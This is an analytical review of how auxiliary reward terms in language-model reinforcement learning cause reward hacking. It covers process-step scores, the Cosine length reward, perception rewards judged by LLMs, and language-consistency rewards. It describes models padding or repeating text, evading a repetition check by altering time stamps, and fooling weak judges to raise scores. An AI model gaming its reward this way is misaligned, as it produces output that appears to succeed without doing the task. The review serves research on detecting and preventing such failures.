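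With a fixed weight, the agent made more than three times as many tool calls as the agent trained on outcomes alone, and it hit a limit in 44 per cent of rollouts. It often kept gathering evidence until it had no turns left to commit a result. On clip selection it did worse than before training. It scored 0.482, about the same as the 0.478 that Zhao and colleagues give for submitting every available clip.

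The judge's rules may explain this. A turn earned +1 for new information relevant to the task, a verified correction, or an edit that made real progress. It earned 0 for routine file operations or for producing a valid file without new progress. In the selection and ordering tasks, the deliverable is a short list in a text file, so inspecting one more clip could score higher on a given turn than writing down the answer. The rules gave −1 for persistent repetition, but when the evidence was a repeated command, the penalty applied only if the identical command produced the same output on three consecutive turns. An agent could avoid it by changing a time stamp between needless inspections.

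For much of the run, the process term looked helpful because the outcome score rose along with the process reward. After update 30, the outcome score fell while the process reward kept rising. This divergence can serve as a warning sign in other runs too. Inspecting the footage is a good habit for an editing agent, up to a point. The main score here graded a file and had nothing to do with the accuracy reward, but the pattern was the same as in mathematics, where the behaviour that earned the auxiliary reward increased at the expense of the result.

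On Fine Cut, however, even the fixed weight beat training on outcomes alone. Zhao and colleagues had the judge rate the untrained model's turns and found that good and bad turns were far more mixed than in the other tasks, with about 17 per cent positive and 36 per cent negative. An outcome score gives every turn in a rollout the same advantage, so rating turns individually adds more information when good and bad turns are mixed. The untrained model also already came close to the turn limit on this task, which left less room for the process term to lengthen its rollouts.

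Lowering the weight to zero kept most of this benefit and removed most of the damage. The decayed run had the best overall score, but nearly all of its lead over outcome-only training came from Fine Cut. On the other three tasks together, the two were almost level, at 0.568 and 0.559. The evidence is limited because each setting had one training run, Fine Cut had 26 test tasks, and the model that graded those tasks had also supplied the outcome reward in training. Zhao and colleagues chose the interval for the decay after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong, so a developer with a new task would not know it in advance. The habit also persisted, with the agent still making almost twice as many tool calls as the outcome-only agent after twenty updates without any process term.

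## Rewards that depend on the length of the reasoning

Step scores made responses longer unintentionally, because each extra step could earn reward, but other rewards are designed to depend on length. A developer may want short answers to easy questions, to save computation, and long reasoning on hard ones, so that the model can try a second approach if the first fails. Rewarding long reasoning is riskier than rewarding short answers, because the easiest way for a model to lengthen a response is to repeat itself.

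Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied such a reward in detail in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They first fine-tuned it on long solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, so it already tried approaches, checked them and backtracked before reinforcement learning began. They then trained it with PPO on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, allowing responses of up to 14,336 tokens.

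### Growth without a length reward

Responses grew even under a plain reward of 1 for a correct answer. Yeo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with this reward, after preparing both in the same way. The models wrote longer and longer chains of thought until they reached the length limit. Responses cut off at the limit had no final answer, so training accuracy fell, eventually to near zero. Therefore, if responses grow under a length reward, that reward is not necessarily the cause.

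The share of responses that hit the length limit levelled off below 100 per cent. Yeo and colleagues suggest that the limit itself acts as a hidden length penalty. A cut-off response gets a reward of 0, and normalisation turns this into a negative advantage when other responses get 1.

*Cliff* (2026) works out when a plain accuracy reward lengthens responses under GRPO. Take a group with N₁ correct rollouts of average length L₁ and N₀ wrong ones of average length L₀. If every token counts equally in the update, the net push towards length is the sum of each rollout's advantage times its length. With rewards of 1 and 0, this comes to

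√(N₁N₀) · (L₁ − L₀)

Training pushes the model towards longer responses only when correct rollouts are longer than wrong ones. Once many rollouts are cut off, the wrong ones are the longest, and training pushes towards shorter responses instead. Yeo and colleagues used PPO, so the derivation doesn't strictly cover their runs, but it is consistent with the levelling off.

The starting model also matters. When Yeo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B directly, without the long solutions, its responses became shorter at first and never exceeded their original length. Its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 52.0 to 77.4 per cent.

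### The Cosine Reward

To control the growth, Yeo and colleagues replaced the plain reward with one that depends on both correctness and length. They wanted it to obey three rules:

- a correct response earns more than a wrong one;
- a short correct response earns more than a long correct one;
- a long wrong response earns more than a short wrong one.

The last rule is meant to make the model think longer when it is unlikely to be right. The formula is

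R(L) = r_L + ½ (r_0 − r_L)(1 + cos(πL / L_max))

where L is the length of the response, L_max is the limit, r_0 is the reward at length zero and r_L is the reward at the limit. (The paper's appendix takes the two boundary values in the opposite order, which contradicts its own definitions of them.) Correct and wrong responses have separate values of r_0 and r_L. In the main experiments, the reward ran from 2 down to 1 for correct responses and from −10 up to 0 for wrong ones. A response that reached the limit earned −10.

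| Length as a share of the limit | 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¾ | Just under 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1.85 | 1.5 | 1.15 | 1 |
| Wrong | −10 | −8.54 | −5 | −1.46 | 0 |

As intended, the Cosine Reward made response length and training accuracy much more stable than they were under the plain reward, and accuracy on the benchmarks improved. The overrun penalty probably helped, because the plain reward gives 0 both to a wrong answer and to a response that never finishes.

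Response length was sensitive to the boundary values. In one variant, the reward for correct responses rose with length from 0 to 10, and wrong ones received nothing. Length grew explosively, and the model finished within the limit less often. Two other variants left the rewards for wrong answers unchanged but made the reward for correct ones fall with length, from 6 to 5 in one and from 10 to 9 in the other. Responses were longer in the 6-to-5 variant. Yeo and colleagues interpret this as learned risk aversion, since a model that gains less from a correct answer must be more certain of it before stopping is worthwhile. Normalisation may also contribute, because it shrinks the length-dependent part of the reward when the gap between right and wrong answers is wider.

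### When padding raises the reward

Suppose the model can't solve a question. A wrong answer after 3,584 tokens, a quarter of the limit, earns −8.54. Padding the same answer to 10,752 tokens, three quarters of the limit, raises the reward to −1.46, a gain of 7.07 points without any progress on the question. Padding a correct answer by the same amount lowers its reward by only 0.71 points.

A long correct answer would earn 1.15, so solving the question is still better. But that is 9.68 points more than a short wrong answer earns, and the model could gain nearly three quarters of the difference just by making the wrong answer longer.

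The incentive isn't limited to questions that are out of reach. Suppose the model answers correctly with probability p, whatever the length of its response. Write W for the range of the reward for wrong answers (here 10) and C for the range for correct ones (here 1). Going from length zero to just under the limit gains W with probability 1 − p and loses C with probability p. Longer responses therefore earn more on average whenever

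p < W / (W + C)

With these settings the break-even point is 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

| Chance of a correct answer | Expected reward at ¼ of the limit | Expected reward at ¾ of the limit | Gain from padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −8.54 | −1.46 | +7.07 |
| 50% | −3.34 | −0.16 | +3.18 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.89 | +0.07 |
| 95% | 1.33 | 1.02 | −0.32 |

Padding raises the expected reward on every question that the model fails more than about one time in eleven, and the increase is largest on the questions the model fails most often.

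### Repetition on hard questions

Yeo and colleagues observed that, with enough training, the model began to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. They also counted how often it wrote "alternatively,", a rough sign that it was switching to another approach. The count fell as training went on, so the extra length did not come from trying more approaches.

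Repetition was worse when training accuracy was low, as the calculation predicts. This is the paper's best evidence that the length reward contributed to the repetition. The paper gives no repetition rate for the plain-reward run, where responses also grew to the length limit, so it isn't clear how much of the repetition would have appeared without the length reward.

They then repeated the run with a repetition penalty, which subtracts 0.05 at each token that belongs to a repeated 40-token sequence. Benchmark accuracy improved and responses became shorter. The penalty is large enough to matter, even beside a reward of −10, because the length reward is spread over thousands of tokens. Between a quarter and three quarters of the length limit, each extra token in a wrong answer adds about 0.001 to the reward, so the penalty for an exactly repeated token is about fifty times as large as that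 gain.

### A discount factor for each reward

The penalty worked better on the repeated tokens themselves than as a single deduction for the whole response. It also worked better with discounting, where each token's share of blame shrinks with its distance from the repetition. PPO normally applies one discount factor γ to all rewards. Yeo and colleagues changed the advantage so that each kind of reward m has its own:

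Â_t = Σ_l Σ_m γ_m^l · r_(m,t+l) − V(s_t)

Here r_(m,t+l) is the reward of kind m that arrives l tokens after token t, and V(s_t) is the value model's prediction. The formula omits a smoothing parameter that PPO often uses, because its value here is 1.

Suppose a response reasons sensibly for a while and then loops for 7,000 tokens, incurring penalties that total 350. A correct answer adds at most 2 to the reward. With a discount factor of 1, every token before the loop receives the full penalty, including those in the sound reasoning. With a factor of 0.99, the discounted penalty is about 5 at the start of the loop and almost zero 1,000 tokens earlier, so the update acts almost entirely on the loop and the text just before it.

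The correctness reward, by contrast, needs little or no discounting, because it arrives once, at the end, and the step that made the solution possible may lie thousands of tokens earlier. With a discount factor of 1, that step gets full credit. With 0.999, a token 5,000 places before the end gets 0.7 per cent of the reward, and with 0.99, a token only 500 places before the end gets the same share. The penalty for hitting the length limit also has to affect much earlier tokens, since the model may have to change course long before it reaches the limit.

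Yeo and colleagues tested six combinations on four benchmarks. TheoremQA has 800 questions that require applying theorems from mathematics, science and finance, and the MMLU-Pro sample has 1,000 exam questions from 14 subjects. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Correctness discount | Repetition discount | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
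| Before reinforcement learning | | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5 | 2.1 | 19.5 | 30.7 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 32.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

Discounting the correctness reward had the larger effect. With a discount factor of 0.99, the model scored below its starting point on all four benchmarks. The evidence for discounting the penalty is weaker. A factor of 0.999 scored 0.3 to 2.3 points higher than no discount on three of the four benchmarks, but a factor of 0.99 scored higher than no discount only on MATH-500. A mild discount on the penalty seems to help, though each setting had only one training run, so the differences could be partly due to chance.

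A low correctness discount also made the model write "alternatively" more often and drop approaches that did not quickly lead to an answer. Yeo and colleagues suggest that this happened because the steps leading up to an answer earned too little credit. The count of "alternatively" fell when the model padded its reasoning and rose when it gave up on approaches too early, so a high count alone isn't a sign of good reasoning.

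### Llama collapses and Qwen does not

Rui, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Inference-Time Compute for Medical Reasoning via Uncertainty Quantification*, ran into the same problem with a different length reward. Their method, AdaThink-Med, trains a model with GRPO to answer easy medical questions briefly and to think longer about hard ones. It adds a length term, weighted at 0.5, to an accuracy reward and a format reward. On easy questions, correct answers earn more when they are shorter. On hard questions, a wrong answer of length L earns

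min(1, ρL / L̄ − 1)

where L̄ is a running average of response lengths on hard questions. The factor ρ lies between 0.5 and 1 and is higher when the model was more certain of its tokens. Hard questions with correct answers and easy questions with wrong answers get no length term.

Rui and colleagues first trained each model for 300 steps without the length term and then for 200 steps with it. For Llama-3.1-8B they report the following averages over six medical benchmarks:

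| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| 300 steps, no length term | 56.72 | 410 |
| 500 steps, no length term | 56.73 | 408 |
| Length term, no repetition penalty | 13.26 | 1,024 |
| Length term and repetition penalty | 55.59 | 64 |

With the length term but without the penalty, the model filled every response to the limit of 1,024 tokens with repeated text. In a control run, which the study by Yeo and colleagues lacks, the same model was trained for the same 500 steps on accuracy and format alone, and its responses stayed at about 400 tokens. This is strong evidence that the length term caused the collapse.

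Two features of the formula could make the problem worse, although Rui and colleagues test neither. First, L̄ rises as responses get longer, so wrong answers must keep getting longer to earn the same reward. Second, ρ favours repetition over exploration. Suppose two wrong answers are each twice the average length. If the model was very uncertain throughout the first, ρ is 0.5 and the length term is 0. If the second is a loop whose tokens the model predicted with little uncertainty, ρ and the length term are both close to 1. Xu and colleagues showed that language models become more certain of a sentence each time they repeat it, so a loop is likely to get a high ρ.

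GRPO adds to the pressure, because accuracy is often tied on hard questions and the length term then counts for more.

Qwen2.5-7B did not need the penalty. With the length term alone, it averaged 54.99 per cent at 106 tokens, compared with 54.74 per cent at 497 tokens before. Rui and colleagues conclude that Qwen2.5 models inherently resist this failure and say the reason needs further study. One model under one reward doesn't establish that Qwen2.5 models are inherently resistant. Other Qwen models have repeated themselves during training, and Cheng and colleagues also saw repetition in Qwen2.5-7B, though with step scores instead of a length reward.

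Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025), in *Gazal-R1*, trained another Qwen model, Qwen3-32B, with the Cosine Reward itself, alongside separate rewards for accuracy and format. They used GRPO on multiple-choice medical questions. They report that the model started repeating phrases to raise its score, so they added a penalty on repeated three-word sequences. Training was still unstable. Around step 526, shortly after the first pass through the data, the model put double asterisks around nearly every word, added meaningless filler and reasoned less coherently, before it recovered. They do not compare runs with and without the penalty, so it is unclear how much the penalty helped.

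They had also removed the KL penalty. *What Broke & Why* attributes repetition to just this combination, a reward for surface features such as length and a weak KL penalty, and recommends a coefficient of at least 0.005. A stronger KL penalty may help, but that value is no guarantee. Yeo and colleagues and Rui and colleagues both used 0.01, and their Llama models repeated themselves anyway. (Coefficients are not strictly comparable between PPO and GRPO.)

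The Cosine Reward doesn't lengthen every model's responses. When Rui and colleagues compared it with their own method, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell to 38.10 per cent, with an average length of 974 tokens. But HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical reasoning model, went from 527 tokens to 200, and Qwen3-32B went from 1,888 to 1,651, with accuracy losses of 2.8 and 1.5 points. (The accuracy and length figures for Qwen2.5-7B are all identical to Llama's, probably because of a copying error, so they don't show how that model responds.) The break-even point, the accuracy above which a model earns more by being brief, may explain part of the difference. It would be 50 per cent if the reward ranges for correct and wrong answers were equal. HuatuoGPT-o1 and Qwen3-32B started at 59 and 68 per cent. But Llama started at 54 per cent, only slightly lower than HuatuoGPT-o1, so accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

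### Limiting the reward for wrong answers

Rewarding length only in correct answers removes the incentive to pad wrong ones. *CODA* (2026) tested this with 8-billion-parameter models. Its reward includes a bonus for longer responses to hard questions, but only when the answer is correct. When wrong answers also received the bonus, the model learned to write longer responses regardless of whether the extra length helped. This is the closest replication of Yeo and colleagues' result, although it concerns length in general rather than repetition.

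Other developers have kept the cosine shape but weakened or removed the part for wrong answers. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) applies the length term, a penalty for writing too much, only to successful responses. *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* (2025) stops the reward from rising beyond a target length, and its formula gives a wrong answer −1 when it is very short and 0 when it reaches the target. A wrong answer below the target can therefore still gain a full point by getting longer, although the paper presents the design as removing the incentive to pad.

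Vision-language models pad their reasoning in much the same way. *Chart-RVR* (2025) trained a model to answer questions about charts, with a reward for longer reasoning. In some cases the model padded its reasoning with newline characters or repetition. Reward hacking in these experiments usually appeared early and could cause a sudden collapse from which the model never recovered. To prevent this, *Chart-RVR* gave half the reward from 100 tokens and the full reward only beyond a higher threshold, so that responses would lengthen gradually. Newlines still counted as length, however. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) uses the same stages but gives a reward of 0 if there are more than five newlines in a row. The model still has an incentive to use other kinds of filler.

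The results in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* look like a counterexample. Qwen3-1.7B earned a bonus of up to 0.3 for short correct answers, and a second length term applied to wrong answers. The three runs gave this second term a weight of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1, and all three collapsed into short responses instead of long ones. Average length on MATH-500 fell from 5,553 tokens to between 901 and 1,453, and accuracy fell from 88.8 per cent to between 62 and 66 per cent.

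The paper is inconsistent about the sign of the second term. The term rewards longer wrong answers in the list of reward formulas, as the Cosine Reward does, but penalises them in the theoretical analysis. Either version should lead to shorter responses. Even if the term favoured length and had its highest weight, the break-even accuracy would be 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 25 per cent, and this model's accuracy was far higher. One of two runs without the second term also collapsed, to 591 tokens, so the bonus for brevity can cause this failure by itself.

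## A reward for describing the image correctly

A vision-language model can reason soundly and still give a wrong answer if it misreads the image, for example by attaching a length to the wrong side of a triangle. In *Perception-R1*, Xiao and colleagues therefore rewarded a model for describing the image correctly as well as for answering correctly. They reported that the image-description reward also made the model repeat itself. This is the most direct case of such an auxiliary reward term causing repetition, although their results support only part of that account.

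### Right answers from misread images

Xiao and colleagues first trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, on geometry problems with accuracy and format rewards only. Three annotators then read the reasoning behind the models' wrong answers on MathVista and MathVerse, two benchmarks of mathematics problems with images. Misread images accounted for 72 per cent of Qwen2-VL's failures on MathVista and 68 per cent on MathVerse. For Qwen2.5-VL, the figures were 78 and 76 per cent.

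The annotators worked on the parts of the benchmarks that depend most on the image, so the share is probably lower elsewhere. But *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar figure for a smaller model, also trained with GRPO. Of 200 errors the model made on four benchmarks, 67 per cent were errors of perception.

An accuracy reward corrects such errors poorly, because a model can misread an image and still get the right answer. In one test problem, a right triangle's altitude of 16 divides the hypotenuse into 8 and x, and the task is to find a side y. The accuracy-trained model used the wrong triangle and got √320, which equals 8√5 and was not one of the four options. It then gave 16√2, 32, and finally wrote that √320 equals 16√5. That equation is false, but 16√5 is the correct option, so this response would have received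 the full accuracy reward in training.

In a sample of 50 MathVista problems, accuracy training raised Qwen2.5-VL's correct answers from 30 to 38, but its correctly read images only from 22 to 24. Fifteen of the 38 correct answers came with a misread image. Xiao and colleagues found no significant change in perception (p = 0.69). Their test uses only the problems where one model read the image correctly and the other didn't. There were six of those, and the test could have detected an improvement only if the trained model had read all six correctly, so accuracy training may well improve perception a little.

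### Checking a response against a list of facts

To reward perception directly, Xiao and colleagues needed to know what each image shows. They had Gemini-2.5-Pro, a Google model, solve the 2,101 training problems in the Geometry3K dataset, and kept the solutions with correct answers. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-32B, then extracted the facts each solution had taken from the figure, as short statements such as "GE = 10". This left 1,442 problems, each with a list of facts.

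The procedure assumes that a model that solved the problem had read the figure correctly. The triangle example shows that this assumption can fail, but Gemini-2.5-Pro seems to have been reliable enough, since a manual check of 100 problems found minor misreadings in four. In a sample of 99 statements, 82 per cent contained information available only from the image. Another 10 per cent needed some reasoning, and 8 per cent repeated something from the problem text, so a model could get a little of the reward by copying the question.

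During training, Qwen2.5-32B acted as the judge and marked each fact 1 or 0 without seeing the image. With the share marked 1 as the visual score, the full reward is

r = 0.1·format + 0.9·accuracy + 0.7·visual + repetition penalty

where the penalty is zero or negative. Leaving the penalty aside, a correct, well-formatted answer that mentions none of the facts earns 1.0. A wrong one that mentions them all earns 0.8.

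The judge is instructed to focus only on whether each fact is present, "not on its correctness or relevance", so a response loses no credit for false statements. For example, a response that gives three different lengths for the same segment, one of them correct, should still get credit from a judge that follows the instructions.

The instructions also include worked examples. In one, the response calls the figure a parallelogram and uses the rule that opposite sides of a parallelogram are equal. But the sample verdict gives 0 for the fact "JKLM is a parallelogram", apparently because the response never states it explicitly. A judge that learns from this example will give higher scores to responses that state every fact, including obvious ones.

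### More repetition

Xiao and colleagues report in one sentence that adding the visual score directly increased repetition in the responses and that this impaired the model's reasoning. They give no repetition rates, and they do not specify the n-gram length or the largest deduction for the repetition penalty.

They also don't propose a mechanism. The most likely one is that the model isn't penalized for restating a fact. Restatement would come easily to the trained model because it tends to describe the image before solving the problem, so the same facts come up twice anyway.

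Two details of the training could have made this worse. Xiao and colleagues removed the KL penalty, as Adly and colleagues had done before their medical model began to repeat phrases. They also trained for 25 passes over the same 1,442 problems. By the later passes, the model had probably learned to solve many of them every time. When every answer in a group is correct, the visual score accounts for most of the differences in reward.

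But some of the repetition probably had nothing to do with the visual score. Xiao and colleagues quote a response from MM-Eureka-7B, which another group trained with accuracy-based rewards and no visual score. The model was asked which arrow in a diagram points to the large ribosomal unit. In one paragraph, it wrote five times that the unit is "not part of the small subunit", and then chose the wrong arrow.

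### The effect on accuracy

The main evidence on impairment comes from an ablation of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that covers all four combinations of including or omitting the visual score and the repetition penalty. The figures below are percentages of correct answers. The last column averages eight benchmarks, the four shown and four that cover a wider range of subjects.

| Added to accuracy and format rewards | MathVista | MathVista, geometry only | MathVerse | MathVision | WeMath | Average of eight |
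|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 68.0 | 68.6 | 47.4 | 25.1 | 61.4 | 47.4 |
| Nothing | 73.3 | 73.2 | 51.3 | 26.6 | 69.5 | 50.6 |
| Repetition penalty | 73.6 | 74.1 | 53.0 | 27.6 | 70.4 | 51.7 |
| Visual score | 73.6 | 74.0 | 52.6 | 26.9 | 68.5 | 51.6 |
| Both | 74.2 | 81.2 | 54.3 | 28.6 | 72.0 | 53.0 |

If "impaired" means that the model reasoned worse than it would have without the visual score, the averages contradict the claim. With the visual score alone, the model averaged about a point higher than with plain GRPO. Among the benchmarks in the table, it scored lower only on WeMath, by one point, and that gap between two single runs could easily be chance.

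The claim could also mean that repetition kept the model from gaining as much as it should have. This reading fits the results better, because adding the penalty to the visual score raised the average by 1.4 points. However, the penalty also raised the average by 1.1 points without the visual score, so most of its benefit came from something already present under plain GRPO. The remaining 0.3 points are a rough estimate of the accuracy lost to repetition caused by the visual score, and a difference that small could be noise.

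The results differ on MathVista's geometry questions, where the penalty and the visual score each added less than a point alone but 8.0 points together. The penalty added 7.2 points with the visual score and only 0.9 without it. This is the ablation's best evidence that the visual score created a problem which the penalty then fixed, and it comes from the kind of problem the model was trained on. But about four fifths of MathVerse is also geometry, and the penalty added 1.7 points on that benchmark with or without the visual score. Adding the penalty to the visual score also raised accuracy on MathVista as a whole by only 0.6 points, so accuracy on its other questions probably fell.

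It is unclear why the penalty helps under plain GRPO. Accuracy training may have made the model repetitive, as the ribosome response suggests, or the penalty may have provided a useful training signal in groups whose responses tied on accuracy. Counting repeated n-grams in the responses from all four runs would help decide between these explanations. It would also show directly whether the visual score increased repetition, which accuracy figures cannot show.

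### The wrong baseline

Xiao and colleagues also tried weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on the visual score. The average over the eight benchmarks stayed between 52.5 and 53.0, as expected when GRPO's normalisation cancels most of the weight.

They compare these runs with one at a weight of 0, which averaged 50.6, and conclude that even a small visual reward brings a large improvement. But the run at 0 is plain GRPO, without the repetition penalty, so the proper comparison is with the penalty alone, which averaged 51.7. Compared with that run, the visual reward adds roughly one point instead of two.

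The same doubt applies to their tests on other models and data. The full reward beat standard GRPO by an average of 2.1 points on the older Qwen2-VL-7B, and by the same margin when they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 16,800 non-geometry problems. If these baselines also had no penalty, as the label "GRPO" suggests, part of each gain may come from the penalty.

The weight runs do not show whether a smaller weight would have reduced the repetition. Testing this would require counting repeated text in runs at different weights without the penalty. The arithmetic of tied groups suggests that a weight of 0.1 would not have reduced repetition much.

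### Judges that a model can fool

The quality of the judge mattered far more than the weight. Xiao and colleagues replaced the 32-billion-parameter judge with smaller models from the same family, and the trained model got worse as the judge got weaker. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, it scored 46.1 per cent on MathVerse and 24.2 on MathVision, below the 47.4 and 25.1 it had scored before training. With weak judges, the visual score rose quickly and levelled off early in training.

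This is reward hacking in the strict sense. The model learned to score well with the judge, and its answers got worse while the measured quality of its descriptions rose, even with an accuracy reward weighted at 0.9.

Random errors in the judging did much less harm. Xiao and colleagues kept the large judge but reversed a fixed share of its verdicts at random. The average over eight benchmarks was about 52 with a tenth reversed and 51.5 with a fifth reversed. They present this as robustness, because both averages are higher than plain GRPO's. But the penalty alone averaged 51.7, so the visual score no longer helped once a fifth of the verdicts were reversed. The model still scored 50.6 per cent on MathVerse, well above the 46.1 it reached with the 7-billion-parameter judge.

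A model can exploit a weak judge's errors but not random ones. If a fifth of all verdicts are reversed at random, a response that reflects a share p of the facts scores 0.2 + 0.6p on average. Better descriptions still earn more, and no choice of wording makes favourable errors more likely. A weak judge's errors depend on the text it reads, so training makes whatever wording it overrates more common. An error rate measured before training therefore poorly predicts how much damage a judge will do.

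Using a stronger judge did not solve the problem either. Xiao and colleagues tried Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a vision-language model, to produce the visual score. It received the image and the response, but no list of facts, and rated how well the two agreed from 0 to 1. The visual score again rose fast and flattened after about 100 training steps. From then on, the accuracy reward stayed lower than in the run that used the list.

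The resulting model scored 54.0 per cent on MathVerse, nearly as high as the model trained with the list, but its 66.0 on WeMath was 3.5 points below plain GRPO. Its average over the four benchmarks in the table was about 55, level with plain GRPO. Xiao and colleagues argue that a text-only judge of the same size did better because it had a definite list of facts to check. When a judge scores an overall impression of agreement instead, no list limits what can earn credit, and the model can learn to produce whatever raises the score.

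### A perception term outside the reward

Wang and colleagues encouraged a model to use the image with a method that needs no judge. For each response, the method computes the token probabilities twice, once with the full image and once with a large part of it, typically 60 per cent, masked. The training objective favours a large KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities. If masking hardly changes them, the model was probably relying on the text of the question.

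This term enters the objective directly, without passing through GRPO's normalisation, so it is not an auxiliary reward term. Normalisation therefore doesn't reduce the effect of its weight, and its results differ greatly from those of the visual score. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, average accuracy was 47.9 per cent without the term.

| Weight of the perception term | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 47.9 |
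| 0.005 | 48.6 |
| 0.01 | 49.3 |
| 0.02 | 49.9 |
| 0.04 | 34.4 |

At the highest weight, training collapsed. The 7-billion-parameter version of the model was more sensitive and collapsed at 0.02.

When Wang and colleagues read the output of the collapsed 7-billion-parameter model, they found unrelated words in the middle of its reasoning rather than loops. The model's entropy, which measures its uncertainty about the next token, had risen, whereas in a loop it falls. A count of repeated n-grams could therefore have missed this failure.

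Wang and colleagues argue that the collapse happens because a KL divergence has no upper limit, so the model can always gain by pushing the two sets of probabilities further apart. They added a second term that keeps entropy low, both with and without the mask. This prevented the larger model from collapsing at a weight of 0.02, but not at 0.04. At 0.02, average accuracy reached 61.7 per cent, compared with 58.8 for plain GRPO.

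The visual score in *Perception-R1* cannot grow without limit in this way, because a response can at most reflect every fact on the list.

### Ever more words for an emotion

A model can also pad its answer when the accuracy reward itself has a loophole. In *AffectGPT-R1*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name the emotions of a person in a short video, using any words and any number of them. Human annotators had supplied the correct words. During GRPO training, the model began to produce long lists of emotion words, many of them redundant.

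The accuracy reward compares the model's list with the annotators'. It first merges synonyms, so "happy" and "joyful" count as one emotion. It then combines precision, the share of the predicted emotions that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct emotions that the model found:

score = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the annotators wrote "happy" and "surprised", and the model answers "happy". Its precision is 1 and its recall is ½, so it scores ⅔. The answer "happy, joyful, cheerful" also scores ⅔, so the model isn't penalized for the extra words.

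A wrong guess at a different emotion lowers the score only slightly. Adding a second emotion raises the score to 1 if it is right and lowers it to ½ if it is wrong, so the guess raises the expected score whenever it has more than a one in three chance of being right. Lian and colleagues explain the long lists in the same way, saying that synonyms don't affect the score and more words may mean more matches.

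Both the visual score and the reward in *AffectGPT-R1* give credit for what the model covers, regardless of how often it covers it. But in *AffectGPT-R1* the padding came from the main reward, so removing an auxiliary term would not have stopped it.

Lian and colleagues corrected this by multiplying the accuracy reward by a factor below 1 whenever the model's list was longer than the annotators'. They tried three versions, whose factors would be 0.25, 0.5 and 0.61 with three correct words and six predicted ones. All three stopped the overlong lists, although the paper reports this only as yes or no, without word counts. Scores on a test set of 532 samples fell slightly, from 68.39 without a penalty to 67.44, 67.79 and 68.05, with the harshest version lowering them the most. Because the penalty multiplies the reward, it has no effect on an answer that scores 0, so it cannot teach the model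 to give shorter wrong answers.

They also tested a perception reward. A vision-language model compared the responses in a group two at a time and judged which fitted the video better. The training program used these comparisons to rank the responses, then gave a reward of 1 to the top half and 0 to the rest. The model scored 64.66 when trained with four other rewards. Adding the perception reward as a fifth lowered the score to 59.53, below the 62.52 it had scored before any reinforcement learning.

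Lian and colleagues suspect that the judging model cannot reliably tell which responses people would prefer, which would make the reward noisy. The ranking would magnify that noise. In their groups of four, it always gave two responses a reward of 1 and two a reward of 0, even if all four described the video equally well. On its own, that split always produces advantages of +1 and −1. In *Perception-R1*, four responses that reflect the same facts should receive the same visual score, in which case the term does not affect the update.

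## Rewards for format, language and brevity

Step scores, length bonuses and visual scores reward a model for putting more into its response, and repetition is an easy way to do that. Developers also add terms that restrict how the model writes. It may have to reason in one language, follow a fixed layout or use fewer words. Repetition seldom increases the reward from these terms. Their usual side effect is weaker reasoning, because the restriction rules out some of the reasoning that led to right answers.

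### Reasoning in one language

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero with GRPO, using only accuracy and format rewards. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, but the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For the next model, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company added a language-consistency reward:

r = accuracy + (words of the chain of thought in the target language / all its words)

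DeepSeek summed the two terms with equal weight. It reports that the second term caused "a slight degradation" in performance in ablations, but that it kept the term because people prefer reasoning they can read.

DeepSeek later published a comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Language consistency remained stable with the language reward. Without it, consistency declined gradually over about 5,000 training steps but stayed above roughly 85 per cent. Accuracy on AIME was about the same in both runs, and accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, was slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek plots these results but does not state the size of the loss. The results may also not carry over to R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

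The reward had the effect DeepSeek wanted but slightly lowered accuracy, so this is a trade-off and not reward hacking. A model could still exploit the formula by adding filler in the target language. If the target is English, a chain of thought with 900 English words and 100 Chinese words scores 0.90, and adding 1,000 words of English filler would raise the score to 0.95. DeepSeek reports no such padding.

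GRPO's normalisation can also magnify small differences in language. If four rollouts are all wrong, but one is entirely in the target language and the others are 98 per cent in it, the first gets the same advantage as a lone correct answer would. The pressure towards a single language is therefore strongest when all the rollouts are equally accurate, which includes the hardest questions, where they all fail.

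Mixing languages may help most on difficult questions. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that models switch between English and Chinese more on these questions, and that reinforcement learning is the main trigger for switching. On MATH-500, models were significantly more accurate when they could mix the two languages than when they were restricted to one during generation. Some of the gap may come from blocking tokens the model would have chosen, whatever their language.

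*Logic-RL* (2025), by contrast, reports that language mixing is associated with significantly worse reasoning. But if models mix languages mostly on hard questions, mixed responses will be wrong more often even if the mixing helps. The MATH-500 comparison avoids this problem because it uses the same questions in both conditions.

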